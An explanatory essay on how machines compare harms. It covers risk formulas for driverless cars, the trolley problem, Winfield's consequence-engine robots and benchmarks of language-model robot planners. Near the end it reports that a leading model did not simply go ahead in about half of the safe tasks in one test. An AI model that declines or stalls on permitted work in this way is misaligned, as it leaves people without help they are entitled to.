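# How machines weigh lives: consequence engines, harm scores and public accountability

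## Why some machines have to compare harms

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take account of right and wrong when they act, and much of it concerns harm. A driverless car, a care robot or a program that shares out a scarce drug may have to choose between actions that would hurt different people. A computer can compare those actions most easily by assigning numbers to how badly each person would fare and how likely that is, then combining them by a rule. The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol built small robots that do this with a consequence engine, a built-in simulator that predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it and restricts what the robot may do.

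Cars raise the problem on ordinary streets. On January 23, 2026, during the morning drop-off at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The US road-safety regulator's file on the crash, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), records minor injuries and no safety operator in the car. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Such cars can also steer to avoid people, and video in FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on video* shows another Waymo car swerving past a person who had just fallen off a scooter into the road.

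In a variation of the Santa Monica case, the car could steer left, but a cyclist is coming the other way. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 90 percent chance of hitting the child at low speed. If it steers left, it will certainly miss the child but has a 10 percent chance of hitting the cyclist at a much higher speed.

Engineers usually compare such options by risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 for no harm to 1 for the greatest possible. Suppose braking carries a 0.9 probability of a slow impact with the child, and steering a 0.1 probability of a fast one with the cyclist. If the harm scores are 0.1 for the child and 0.8 for the cyclist, the risk is 0.09 for braking and 0.08 for steering, so the car steers.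 If the child's harm score is 0.08 instead, the risk of braking falls to 0.072, and the car brakes. A change of 0.02 in one harm score changes who is put in danger, even though the situation on the street is the same.

With more than one possible outcome per action, the products add up. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, wrote the sum as

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

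where *X* is the set of outcomes that one path could lead to, *s(x)* is the severity of an outcome and *P(x | X)* is its probability if the car takes that path. His example is a two-lane bridge on which a bus veers into the car's lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for itself alone. It can meet the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, where it escapes altogether if the bus swings back and has a severe crash if, as is likely, the bus does not. Only squeezing past offers any hope of avoiding a crash, and it may still have the worst expected result. Goodall thought the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally, because someone has to put death, injury and damaged property on one scale.

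### Rankings that nobody wrote

A designer could avoid harm scores by making the car brake in its lane every time, but that rule still works as a ranking, even where the physics favours it. With the child ahead and the cyclist to the left, a car that always brakes favours the cyclist, whatever the odds. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argued from braking and tyre grip that braking in lane is always the least risky response for a single car, but allowed that other vehicles complicate matters. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, point out that when three cars follow one another and the first makes an emergency stop, full braking by the middle car is not always the least harmful choice, since it can cause a collision that gentler braking would have avoided.

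Leaving people out of the sum has a similar effect. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenes with a planner that could count the risk to its own car, the risk to everyone else, or both. In one scene, a car turning left at a T-junction pulled out ahead of an approaching vehicle when the planner counted only the car's own risk, but waited when it counted both. Across all the scenes, counting both cut the risk to other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent and raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. A planner that ignores the risk to the other vehicle gives that risk a weight of zero, where a weight is the number that sets how much a consideration counts.

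Some driving programs contain no formula of this kind. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes one that learned by imitating human drivers, without any hand-coded driving rules. Nobody specified what it should do when it can't avoid both a child and a cyclist, but it will still act. An observer could run it through thousands of such scenes and work out which harms it accepts to avoid others. The resulting ranking might be inconsistent, and it would describe the program's behavior rather than a list the program consults.

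A human driver in the same situation improvises, but the automated car, as Goodall stressed, acts on logic that somebody developed months or years earlier, with time to think about it.

### Certain deaths, spread risks and scarce drugs

The trolley problem, the standard philosophical case about choosing between lives, goes back to Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver of a runaway tram has a choice of two narrow tracks. The first has five workmen on it and the second has only one, and the tram will kill whoever is in its way. Foot assumed we would say without hesitation that he should steer towards the one man. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The numbers are the same, but the idea appals most of us. In a later variant, retold in New Statesman (2025),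 a bystander can stop the train only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, and most people think that is wrong too. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called the contrast "a lovely, nasty difficulty".

Hardly any machine will face the trolley problem in its pure form, with known victims and certain deaths. Foot herself remarked that a real man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, describes the trolley problem as fairly simple compared with driving, because it has one decision and known results, whereas in driving even the car's surroundings are uncertain. Engineers do sometimes pose the problem. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes a car with two occupants that must hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians, and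 compares the predicted injuries.

Every trip a driverless car makes involves small risks spread over many people. The car has to choose how fast to take a curve and whether to cross the centre line to give a cyclist room. Suppose a slightly higher speed near schools adds a one-in-a-million chance per trip of killing someone. No passenger would notice the difference, but NHTSA estimated that 3,067 vehicles ran the same Waymo driving system as the car in Santa Monica, and at twenty trips a day each, they would complete a million trips in a little over two weeks. NHTSA's investigation likewise covered the car's choices before the child appeared, including whether its speed was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time.

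Economists would call the pedestrian whom such a fleet will some day kill a statistical life, because the death is predictable but the victim's identity is not. The man on the tram track is an identified life. Foot noticed that we treat the two differently. We accept better schooling even if statistics predict that more suicides will follow, but we refuse to kill anyone for cancer research. Her examples also differ in that the suicides would be a side effect and the killings a means, so they can't show that a death counts for less when the victim is unidentified. They do show how easily a policy with predictable deaths passes as ordinary administration. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) recommends that designers consider who bears the risk as well as its size, including how vulnerable people are and whether they took the risk voluntarily and consented to it. These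 factors distinguish a passenger who chose the ride from a child on the pavement.

Medicine involves a different kind of choice. In another of Foot's examples, one patient needs the whole stock of a drug to survive and five others need a fifth of it each. The doctor injures nobody and only decides whom to help. Programs that rank patients on transplant waiting lists already make such choices. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor imagined relief robots making them after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, perhaps more fairly than people did then. The patients are identifiable, like the men on the track, but the benefit to each has to be estimated as a probability, as harm does on the road.

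### Counting results and keeping rules

Consequentialism is the view that the right action is the one with the best results. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, adds up the good and bad for everyone affected. Deontology is the view that duties forbid or require some actions regardless of the total. In the example, a consequentialist car compares 0.09 with 0.08 and steers. A deontologist may object that the cyclist was in no danger until the car turned.

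Deontologists don't all agree about this, though. Foot explained her cases by separating the duty not to injure people from the duty to help them, which is generally weaker. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would injure one man to help others. A car already heading towards a child seems to be in the tram driver's position, so Foot's duties would allow it to steer away if that really were the lesser injury. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the opposite rule from Kant. The paper's program chooses between holding course and swerving, and its "Kantian" setting counts holding course as correct in all 200 crash scenarios.

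Both approaches misfire when a machine applies them literally. A car that minimises the cost of a crash would, as Goodall observes, hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmeted rider is less likely to suffer costly brain damage. This would penalise riders for taking precautions. A car under an absolute ban on harming people might never set off, since every trip carries some risk. To make the ban usable, someone has to choose the probability of injury at which it applies. An optional part of the program by Mbrice and colleagues goes further and treats the prohibition itself as a very large harm score. It deducts 100 points for swerving into a pedestrian, enough to outweigh any reward the program could earn.

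Working systems will probably mix the two. Goodall points to radiation protection, which tries to keep total exposure low and also caps the dose any one person may receive.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Roboticists often place their machines on the philosopher James Moor's four-level scale of ethical agents. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that ride camels in Qatar and so reduce the exploitation of children. An implicit ethical agent has safety considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the account before it pays out. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, uses a kitchen knife as an example of an impact agent and the blunt plastic knife that comes with airline food as an example of an implicit one. An explicit ethical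 agent can process ethical information about a situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor's examples come from fiction and include Isaac Asimov's law-abiding robots. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is an adult human.

On this scale the car that always brakes is an implicit agent. A car that scores the risk to each person and compares the totals is harder to place. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including Winfield's own. They called the robots "certainly implicit and, arguably, explicit" agents, but admitted that the line between the two is disputed. Critics say that such robots merely extend safe behaviour and should be called "safety plus". Winfield and colleagues reply that an act is ethical because of the intention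 behind it, and that the designers supply the intention. This argument seems too broad, since it would also cover the airline knife, whose designer meant well too. A better reason for calling the robots explicit is that they predict what will happen to someone else and change their actions because of it. As of July 2025, Winfield knew of no ethical robot in use outside the laboratory.

### Written rules and learned judgements

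Moor left open how an explicit agent would get its ethics. Programmers might write them in, or the machine might learn them from examples. Either method can work with deontology or consequentialism, as two early programs described by Goodall show. Jeremy was utilitarian and followed a written formula, multiplying the intensity, duration and probability of each benefit or harm. The same team's MedEthEx, a program for medical dilemmas, was built on duties and learned how to balance them from test cases and expert judgement. A single machine can also combine a written formula with learning. In the braking study by Wang and colleagues, a written formula sets the harm of a collision, which grows with the square of the difference in speed, and the middle car learns by trial and error how to brake to keep that harm low.

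Anyone who dislikes the 0.1 for the child in a written formula can find it and argue about it. A program that learns from examples can reflect considerations that nobody managed to write down, but it can also drift from what its makers intended. Mbrice and colleagues trained their program on the choices of human raters, who saw pairs of crash responses and picked the more ethical one. The program agreed with a written rule to minimise casualties in only 42.5 percent of the test scenarios. The team concludes that the raters preferred a car that sacrificed itself or did nothing to one that steered the harm towards someone else.

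That may be right, but the study had only two raters and 40 test scenarios. Swerving left was also the correct answer in half of the full set, so a program that had only failed to learn that move would have scored badly too. The program did much better when the team removed the human comparisons from its training, so the comparisons do seem to have caused the gap. The sample is too small to tell whether they carried a moral view or mostly noise.

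A decision about the child and the cyclist involves the same steps whether engineers wrote the machine's rules or the machine learned them, though a learned driver may merge several steps. The machine predicts what each action would do to the people nearby, scores those harms, combines different people's scores using an aggregation rule (plain addition in the example), and chooses an action. Somebody then has to answer for the choice. In Santa Monica, that began five days after the crash, when NHTSA opened its investigation.

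## How a consequence engine predicts and chooses

Until 2014 Winfield thought it impossible to build a robot that chose its actions by ethical rules. He changed his mind after thinking about very simple cases. Someone who sees a stranger about to walk into a hole in the pavement will probably intervene, partly out of good character and partly because they can predict what will happen to the stranger. Roboticists could already make such predictions with the simulators they use to test control programs before running them on real machines, and Winfield's idea was to put a simulator inside the robot.

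In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) trace the idea behind the consequence engine to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small model of the world in its head could use it to try out several actions and respond to dangers before they arose.

### Inside the engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) sets out the design and tests it on the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. At the start of each cycle, a tracking system supplies the position and heading of the robot and of everyone near it, and the simulation starts from there. The simulator has three parts: a model of the world and its physics, a model of the robot and the others, and an exact copy of the robot's own control program. With this copy, the simulated robot swerves round an obstacle if the real one would, instead of always going straight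 to its destination.

The engine takes the first action on its list, runs the simulation forward as if the robot had chosen it, and records what happens to everyone. An evaluator assigns danger scores to the outcome. A separate layer, the safety/ethical logic, then applies the rule for which actions are acceptable. The engine goes through the whole list before passing its results to the part of the controller that selects actions.

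The consequence engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary control loop, and the robot can drive about without it. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield compared the engine to a governor and stressed that it only rules actions out. But an engine that rules out every action except one in effect determines what the robot does, and in a rescue it comes close to doing that.

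The simulator's speed limited how far ahead the e-puck could look and how many actions it could compare. The team used Stage, an open-source simulator that ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in the half-second between decisions. The team chose to look ten seconds ahead, which left time to simulate about 30 actions. Looking twenty seconds ahead would have halved that number. Each action was to drive to one point on a six-by-five grid, which covered a square metre around the hole and the robot's goal. Some of the points lay inside the hole. Stage needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so it ran on a laptop that exchanged data with the robot over wifi.

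The simulator follows each action to its end without allowing for a change of course halfway. Two successive choices among 30 actions would already make 900 combinations, thirty times the budget. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) point out in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that their own version of the engine can't detect when a harmless-looking action will lead to a position from which only bad actions remain.

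The engine models other people even more crudely, assuming that a person will keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, roughly as someone absorbed in a phone would. It also runs only one simulation per action, so it predicts one outcome for each, whereas Goodall's sum allows for several.

Crude predictions were good enough for plain collision avoidance. Blum and colleagues sent a robot with the engine down a corridor where five other robots wandered about, and counted anything closer than 22 centimetres as dangerous. Robohub's *Simulation based internal models for safer robots* reports that a measure of this danger fell from an average of about 20 percent with a robot that only reacted to obstacles to zero with the engine, though the robot with the engine took slightly longer and travelled slightly farther.

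### Four ways to approach a hole

Winfield and colleagues explained the ethical part with an imaginary scene. A robot and a human are both heading for a hole deep enough to seriously endanger either. The robot has four possible actions, and the evaluator scores the harm of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A low-speed collision scores 4.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted outcome |
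|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls into the hole |

A robot that used only its own column would turn left or stand still. Going ahead right is the only action that helps the human, but it gives the robot a harm score of 4.

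The team made these numbers up for the example, whereas some designers of driverless cars take theirs from injury records. The numbers also combine probability with severity. Winfield and colleagues give the maximum score of 10 to an outcome they describe as "likely to fall into a hole", so a fall that was certain could not score any higher.

The rule for choosing has two branches. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot may take any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it must take one of the actions that leave the human least unsafe. In the example, the human's scores differ, so the second branch applies. The robot goes ahead right because 4 is the lowest number in her column. "Equally safe" also covers people the robot can't help. If all four actions gave the human a 10, the first branch would apply, and the robot would stay out of the hole.

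Winfield and colleagues noticed that this closely matches the First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. In Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield extended the comparison to the Third Law, under which a robot must protect itself as long as this doesn't conflict with the first two. That law corresponds to the branch that lets the robot look after itself when it can make no difference to the human. The Second Law, on obeying orders, has no counterpart because this robot isn't given orders.

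The first half of Asimov's First Law forbids colliding with the human and the second half forbids standing by while she falls, but the law doesn't rank the two. The robot's scores do. A collision counts 4 and a fall counts 10, so the robot may hurt her a little to spare her something worse. Anyone who agrees with Foot that the duty not to injure is generally stronger than the duty to help might want a collision caused by the robot to count for more than the same collision caused by accident, but the table doesn't include who caused the harm. Winfield and colleagues did not claim that an ethicist would accept their robot as ethical in any formal sense.

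### The sum the robots ran

The e-pucks did not use the rule in this form. According to Dennis and colleagues, their program gave each action a weighted sum of four things: how close it took the robot to its goal, whether it put the robot in danger, whether it put one of the "humans" in danger, and how close it took the robot to them. The robot then picked the action with the highest total. One way to write this is

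$$S(a) = w_1\,G(a) - w_2\,R(a) - w_3\,H(a) + w_4\,C(a)$$

where *G(a)* is the robot's closeness to its goal after action *a*. *R(a)* is 1 if the simulation shows the robot in danger and 0 if not, *H(a)* is the same for a human, and *C(a)* is the robot's closeness to a human in danger. The *w*'s are the weights. The closeness term stays at zero until the simulation shows somebody in danger, and then it draws the robot towards that person. Winfield and colleagues found that they could have done without it, but that it made the robot react much faster.

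The written rule doesn't mention the robot's goal, but a sum allows progress towards that goal to outweigh a human's safety. Suppose one action takes the robot almost to its goal, for 9 points, while a human falls into the hole. Another action saves the human but leaves the robot far from its goal, for 2 points. If danger to a human subtracts 5 points and the other terms are equal, the totals are 4 and 2, so the robot heads for its goal, whereas under the written rule it would have saved the human. If danger to a human subtracts 100 points, the totals are −91 and 2, and the robot saves the human, as it would under the rule.

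The hole example can go wrong in the same way. In his 2025 account, Winfield described ahead right as the action with the lowest combined values, which suggests adding the two columns. The sums are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so ahead right wins. But if a collision scored 6 instead of 4 for both the robot and the human, its sum would be 12, and the robot would get a lower sum by standing still while the human fell. The rule would still choose the collision, since 6 is less than 10. Giving the human's score a larger weight can make the sum agree with the rule. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, any weight above 10 is enough, because one point of harm to the human then outweighs the maximum harm to the robot.

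Dennis and colleagues report that the 2014 team chose its weights so that one sufficiently bad outcome would rule out an action, however good the action was otherwise. In Blum and colleagues' corridor tests, the penalty for a dangerous action was typically 100 times the highest score any action could get for serving the robot's task.

Strict priority has its own drawback, because the slightest difference to the human outweighs any harm to the robot. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that can escape destruction only by moving a little too close to a person. That might well be acceptable, but a program that always ranks humans first cannot allow it.

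### One human, then two

The e-pucks drove around an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with an imaginary hole 60 centimetres square. The robot with the engine, which the team called A after Asimov, had the hole in its world model from the start. In the first trial A was alone, and a direct route to its goal would have taken it into the hole. It steered round the hole every time.

For the second trial the team added another e-puck, H, as a stand-in for the human. H drove straight at the hole, which it could not detect, and swerved only to avoid obstacles. A set off as before, but turned aside once its simulation showed H falling in, and drove into H's path. H swerved to avoid A, which took it away from the hole. In a typical run A turned aside four seconds after the start, intercepted H at 5.6 seconds and reached its own goal at 14.8 seconds.

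A saved H in every run. H's obstacle avoidance always acted before the collision that scores 4 in the table could happen. A never fell into the hole, so the experiments did not test whether it would fall in to save H.

A's predictions were slightly wrong because H never drove perfectly straight. But A replaced them every half-second with new ones that started from H's actual position, and the error shrank as the two robots drew closer.

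When Winfield began to write up the results, he wanted to report more than that the robot worked, so the team added a second proxy human, H2, and started H and H2 at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, for a total of 22 rescues out of a possible 66. Winfield thought A clearly had time to reach one of them even in the runs where it saved neither.

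The videos showed A starting towards one proxy human, turning towards the other, and reaching neither in time. *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, a set of slides by Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), describes the robot as effectively memoryless. It kept no record of what it had chosen half a second earlier, so it chose again each cycle, and with H and H2 in matching positions, a tiny change in the predictions could change which option had the better total. Choosing afresh had corrected A's errors when there was one human to save, but with two it kept A from committing to either.

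A saved as many as it did because of small, accidental differences in where and when the robots started. Sometimes the simulation showed one robot in danger first, and A was already on its way when the other appeared to be in danger too. In the three double rescues, A saved the first robot quickly enough to reach the second.

The team chose not to write a tie-breaking rule because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds, and because they wanted to see what the robot would do in an evenly balanced dilemma. This makes sense for an experiment, but as a policy it would lead to avoidable deaths. If A had time to save one of them in every run, choosing by a single coin toss at the start of each run would have rescued at least 33 of the 66, without treating one life as more important than another.

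The slides mention having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but describe this as "just as bad". That seems too harsh for these 33 runs. The objection is stronger when circumstances change, for example if H turned away from the hole unaided while H2 kept going.

Even without the rule, the robot may not treat the two humans alike. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid, where they could formally verify its choices. They ranked humans above robots but neither human above the other. Human 1 never fell into the hole, while human 2 fell into it about 72 percent of the time. The robot always moved first to the square nearest its goal that it could safely reach. That square was in a corner, and the hole lay between it and human 2.

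### Walking robots that take orders

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to the NAO, a humanoid robot, and added Asimov's Second Law. Their 3 by 2.5 metre arena held two small tables, A and B, and the experimenters designated one of them as dangerous. One NAO, the ethical robot, had the engine. Another acted as a proxy human and could tell the ethical robot, out loud, to go to either table. The proxy human walked at about 3 centimetres a second and the ethical robot at about 8, which gave the ethical robot time to block the proxy human's path. Each robot stopped if it came within half a metre of the other.

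Instead of 30 grid points, this robot compared at most five places to walk to: the two tables and three points along the human's expected path. It inferred the path from where the human was looking. Vanderelst and Winfield defended the short list with evidence that people, too, weigh only two or three strategies at a time. About once a second the robot simulated each option and scored the final position of the human, and its own, with the formula

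$$I = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

where *d* is the distance in metres from the dangerous table. A high score is good here, unlike in the hole example. Someone who ends up at the table scores 0.08, someone 25 centimetres away scores 0.5, and someone half a metre away scores 0.92. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the 10 and the 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

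The robot then combined the scores. If the human's score was above 0.75, which takes a distance of about 36 centimetres, the human counted as safe. The option was then worth the robot's own safety score, plus 0.75 if it obeyed an order or minus 0.75 if it disobeyed one. If the human's score was 0.75 or less, the option was worth only that score. To keep noise from making the robot switch back and forth, the engine imposed the best option only if it beat the next best by at least 0.2.

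Four experiments tested the order of the laws, using the same code throughout and showing five trials of each:

- The robot started out for table B, which was dangerous, while the human stood still. It went to table A instead.
- The human ordered the robot to go to the dangerous table. It went.
- The human walked towards danger at table A. The robot, which had been heading for B, cut the human off, coming closer to the danger than the human did, and then carried on to B.
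- The human walked towards danger after ordering the robot to go to B. The robot stopped the human first and obeyed the order afterwards.

*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, includes a control for the last of these. The robot disobeyed the order to walk to the dangerous table only when the human needed rescuing. When the human's destination was safe, it followed the order and did not interfere.

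That version used a different formula, in which the robot's own safety stopped counting towards the score once the human had given an order. If the human was in no danger, all the options scored the same, and the engine let the robot carry on as ordered. The 2017 version instead adds points for obedience. Both formulas produced the same behaviour in the four experiments, so an observer could not have told which one the robot was using.

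The 2017 formula also departs from Asimov's ranking of the laws in cases the experiments did not cover. Suppose that obeying an order would leave the human 25 centimetres from the danger, for a score of 0.5. Stopping the human would mean disobeying, and even a perfectly safe robot would then score at most 1 minus 0.75, or 0.25. The robot would therefore obey and leave the human in a position that is dangerous by its formula. In the experiments, the human was heading all the way to the dangerous table, where the human's score drops to 0.08 and a rescue can score higher.

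*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes some later NAO trials. In one set, the robot could call out "danger!" to the proxy human. If the proxy human answered that it understood, the robot reclassified it from irresponsible to responsible and let it walk on. The hole example has no such option, although shouting a warning would often be the obvious first step. The paper also mentions how easily the same engine can make a robot deceptive or aggressive.

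In another set of trials, the robot again faced two proxy humans heading for danger. It switched from one to the other in three of five trials, so the margin of 0.2 had not stopped the dithering, and Winfield called the robot "pathologically indecisive". *Could we make a moral machine* describes a video in which the robot saves both humans, so at least there the indecision did less damage than it had with the e-pucks. Winfield also noticed that the robot would favour the slower of the two humans, an unintended side effect of how it selected actions. Perhaps a slower walker leaves more points that the robot can reach in time.

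### Replacing the score with an order

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues repeated the four NAO experiments without reducing each option to a single score, which they considered hard for people to understand and hard to verify. Their program compares options in pairs, using criteria in a fixed order. It first compares the human's distance from danger. If that doesn't separate two options, it compares how near each would bring the robot to the place the human had ordered it to go, and after that the robot's own distance from danger.

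Bremner and colleagues also changed where the options come from. A list of 30 points works in a small arena, but in most real settings no list of practical length would cover everything a robot might do. Their program therefore starts with the robot's normal options and adds three interception points only if all of those leave the human too close to danger. The robot behaved as intended in all four experiments, though they report only one representative trial of each.

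This version has no weights, but it still needs numerical thresholds. Two options tie on a criterion if both meet its threshold, which for danger was a distance of at least 1.5 metres. Without thresholds, a centimetre's difference in the human's distance from danger would override every lower-ranked criterion. Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for the robot's own danger could make it more prone to protect itself.

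A fifth experiment showed how much these details can matter, even when Asimov's laws stay in the same order. The team added a low-priority rule that, while the human was still far from danger, the robot should prefer a meeting point where it would have longer to wait. They also cut the danger thresholds to one metre so that the new rule had room to work in the small arena. The robot now met the human squarely on its path instead of arriving from the side, but much closer to the danger.

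A fixed order of laws also gives a robot no way to choose between two humans in equal danger when it can save only one. Bremner and colleagues list this among the known shortcomings of Asimov's laws.

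## Why roboticists call the problem unsolved

The Bristol robots rescued stand-ins for people in arenas where the experimenters had decided beforehand what was dangerous. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report on a seminar about such work, Fisher, List and colleagues described two remaining problems. Philosophers have to put ethics into a form that a machine can use, and engineers have to build the machine. Both problems are still open, although some of the reasons have changed.

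### Recognising who is at risk

In the NAO experiments by Bremner and colleagues, a four-camera system reported the robots' positions 30 times a second. A care robot would have to work out for itself where everyone was and what was dangerous. In their 2019 overview of machine ethics, Winfield and colleagues add that it would also need to judge how serious the danger is for a particular person. A fall is worse for someone frail, and a nurse's presence also changes the risk. They thought this was hard even in a laboratory, and wrote that a machine that could reliably perceive and then resolve a dilemma on a real street was "far beyond the state of the art".

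Since then, roboticists have increasingly used large language models to plan what robots do. These models contain a lot of information about what hurts people, which is the best reply to the 2019 objection. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they use that information when planning. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby, and can either leave it on the table or shut it in a drawer. Both plans achieve the goal, and nobody tells the model that the first is dangerous. A program then checks each step of the model's plan against a hidden list of dangerous conditions.

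The team ran 23 models on 1,044 hard tasks. The best planner, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 percent of the tasks, but it produced dangerous plans for more than 28 percent. The safest model, OpenAI's GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting, put someone or something in danger in nearly one in five of its workable plans. The models worked from written descriptions, so errors in visual perception can't explain these failures.

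Zhang and colleagues found that a simple product predicts how often a model plans safely:

$$S \approx F \times I$$

Here *F* is the share of tasks for which the model's plan works, *I* is the share for which the plan avoids danger, whether or not it works, and *S* is the share for which it does both. A model whose plans work half the time and avoid danger half the time will produce a safe, workable plan about a quarter of the time. Among the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to *F* but only 4.5 to *I*. The larger models therefore looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked.

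Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones by giving them an instruction and pictures of a scene. The model had to choose a type of response (such as going ahead, refusing, asking a question, taking a precaution or calling for human help), identify the hazard and propose a next step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting all three right in 56.1 percent of single-image tasks and 61.5 percent of tasks with a sequence of images.

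In the single-image tasks, the model chose the right type of response 72.6 percent of the time, and in 69.6 percent of tasks it also identified the hazard correctly. The larger drop, to 56.1 percent, came when it also had to say what to do next. It never agreed to a harmful request, and it went ahead in only 4.6 percent of the cases that called for refusal, a question or a precaution. But in 49.2 percent of the safe tasks, it did not simply go ahead. When three more experts labelled a sample of the single-image tasks, their majority choice of response matched the reference answer 94 percent of the time.

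For the best models, then, spotting a hazard may now be easier than responding sensibly to it. But the scenes in this test came from a video generator, and real rooms may be harder to interpret. A consequence engine must also estimate the risk a hazard poses, such as how likely a particular person is to slip on a wet floor and how badly she would be hurt. Neither test required models to make such estimates.

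### When written rules run out

Even a robot with perfect perception would need a rule for choosing between two people in equal danger, and the e-puck team deliberately left one out. Winfield and colleagues argued in 2019 that society as a whole would have to agree on such rules, because it would have to take responsibility for the casualties. That is reasonable, but until society agrees, a machine already in use will still act in some way, as the dithering e-pucks did.

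Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a simpler example at the World Economic Forum. An animal is standing in the road. If the car drives on, it kills the animal and has a one-in-a-million chance of hurting the driver. If it swerves, the animal lives, but the chance of hurting the driver rises to one in 100,000. According to the engineering magazine Create Digital, Moore said "someone has to write that number", meaning how many animals one human life is worth, and suggested it could be a thousand, a million or a billion.

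If "hurting" means killing, swerving raises the chance of a human death by nine in a million. The car should swerve only if a human life is worth fewer than about 111,000 animals. It swerves with Moore's first number but not with the other two. Better sensors would make the probabilities more accurate, but the engineer would still have to choose among the three numbers.

Written rules also leave out circumstances that nobody thought of. Dennis and colleagues admit that their engine judges an outcome equally bad whatever the context, which is too simple for a home where a robot has to weigh someone's privacy against the need to report a problem. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes rules for a care robot that cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns. The academic experts who reviewed the rules generally found them correct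 and suggested only minor wording changes, but one proposed refining the first rule with two others to give the user more autonomy. A review like this can find missing rules but can't show that the set is complete.

A machine can instead learn principles from cases. Susan and Michael Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist, worked on a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, skipping the dose may harm her, but insisting overrides her wishes. The Andersons gave a program examples of such conflicts that ethicists had resolved, and it searched them for the pattern. In a test described by Winfield and colleagues, five ethicists agreed with the decisions of the Andersons' system, GenEth, between 75 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the subject. They disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

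Critics of learned principles usually complain that nobody can see why the program arrived at them. Bremner and colleagues reply that GenEth expresses what it learns as an explicit principle, which it can use to explain its decisions. This works for learning methods that produce logical rules, as GenEth's does, but not for large neural networks. A readable principle can also be wrong. Winfield and colleagues warn that the training cases may be biased, and that a principle learned in one setting may fail in another.

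### Combining rules and learning

In 2015, many roboticists expected the best machines to combine written rules with learning, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to do it. Researchers have since built various hybrids. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) combines explicit norms with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a language model works with a human user to turn broad ethical principles into specific rules for a robot's planner. According to the paper, earlier hybrids typically still needed a lot of manual work to encode rules or examples.

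*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) goes further and has models write the rules. Given undesirable situations, the models draft rules in ordinary language to prevent them, then amend the rules. This answers part of the old complaint, since the rules can cover many more situations than an engineer would list and anyone can read them. But a reader still can't tell how the robot's model will apply them in a particular kitchen. The model may put a knife on a table near a child even when a rule clearly forbids leaving sharp objects near children.

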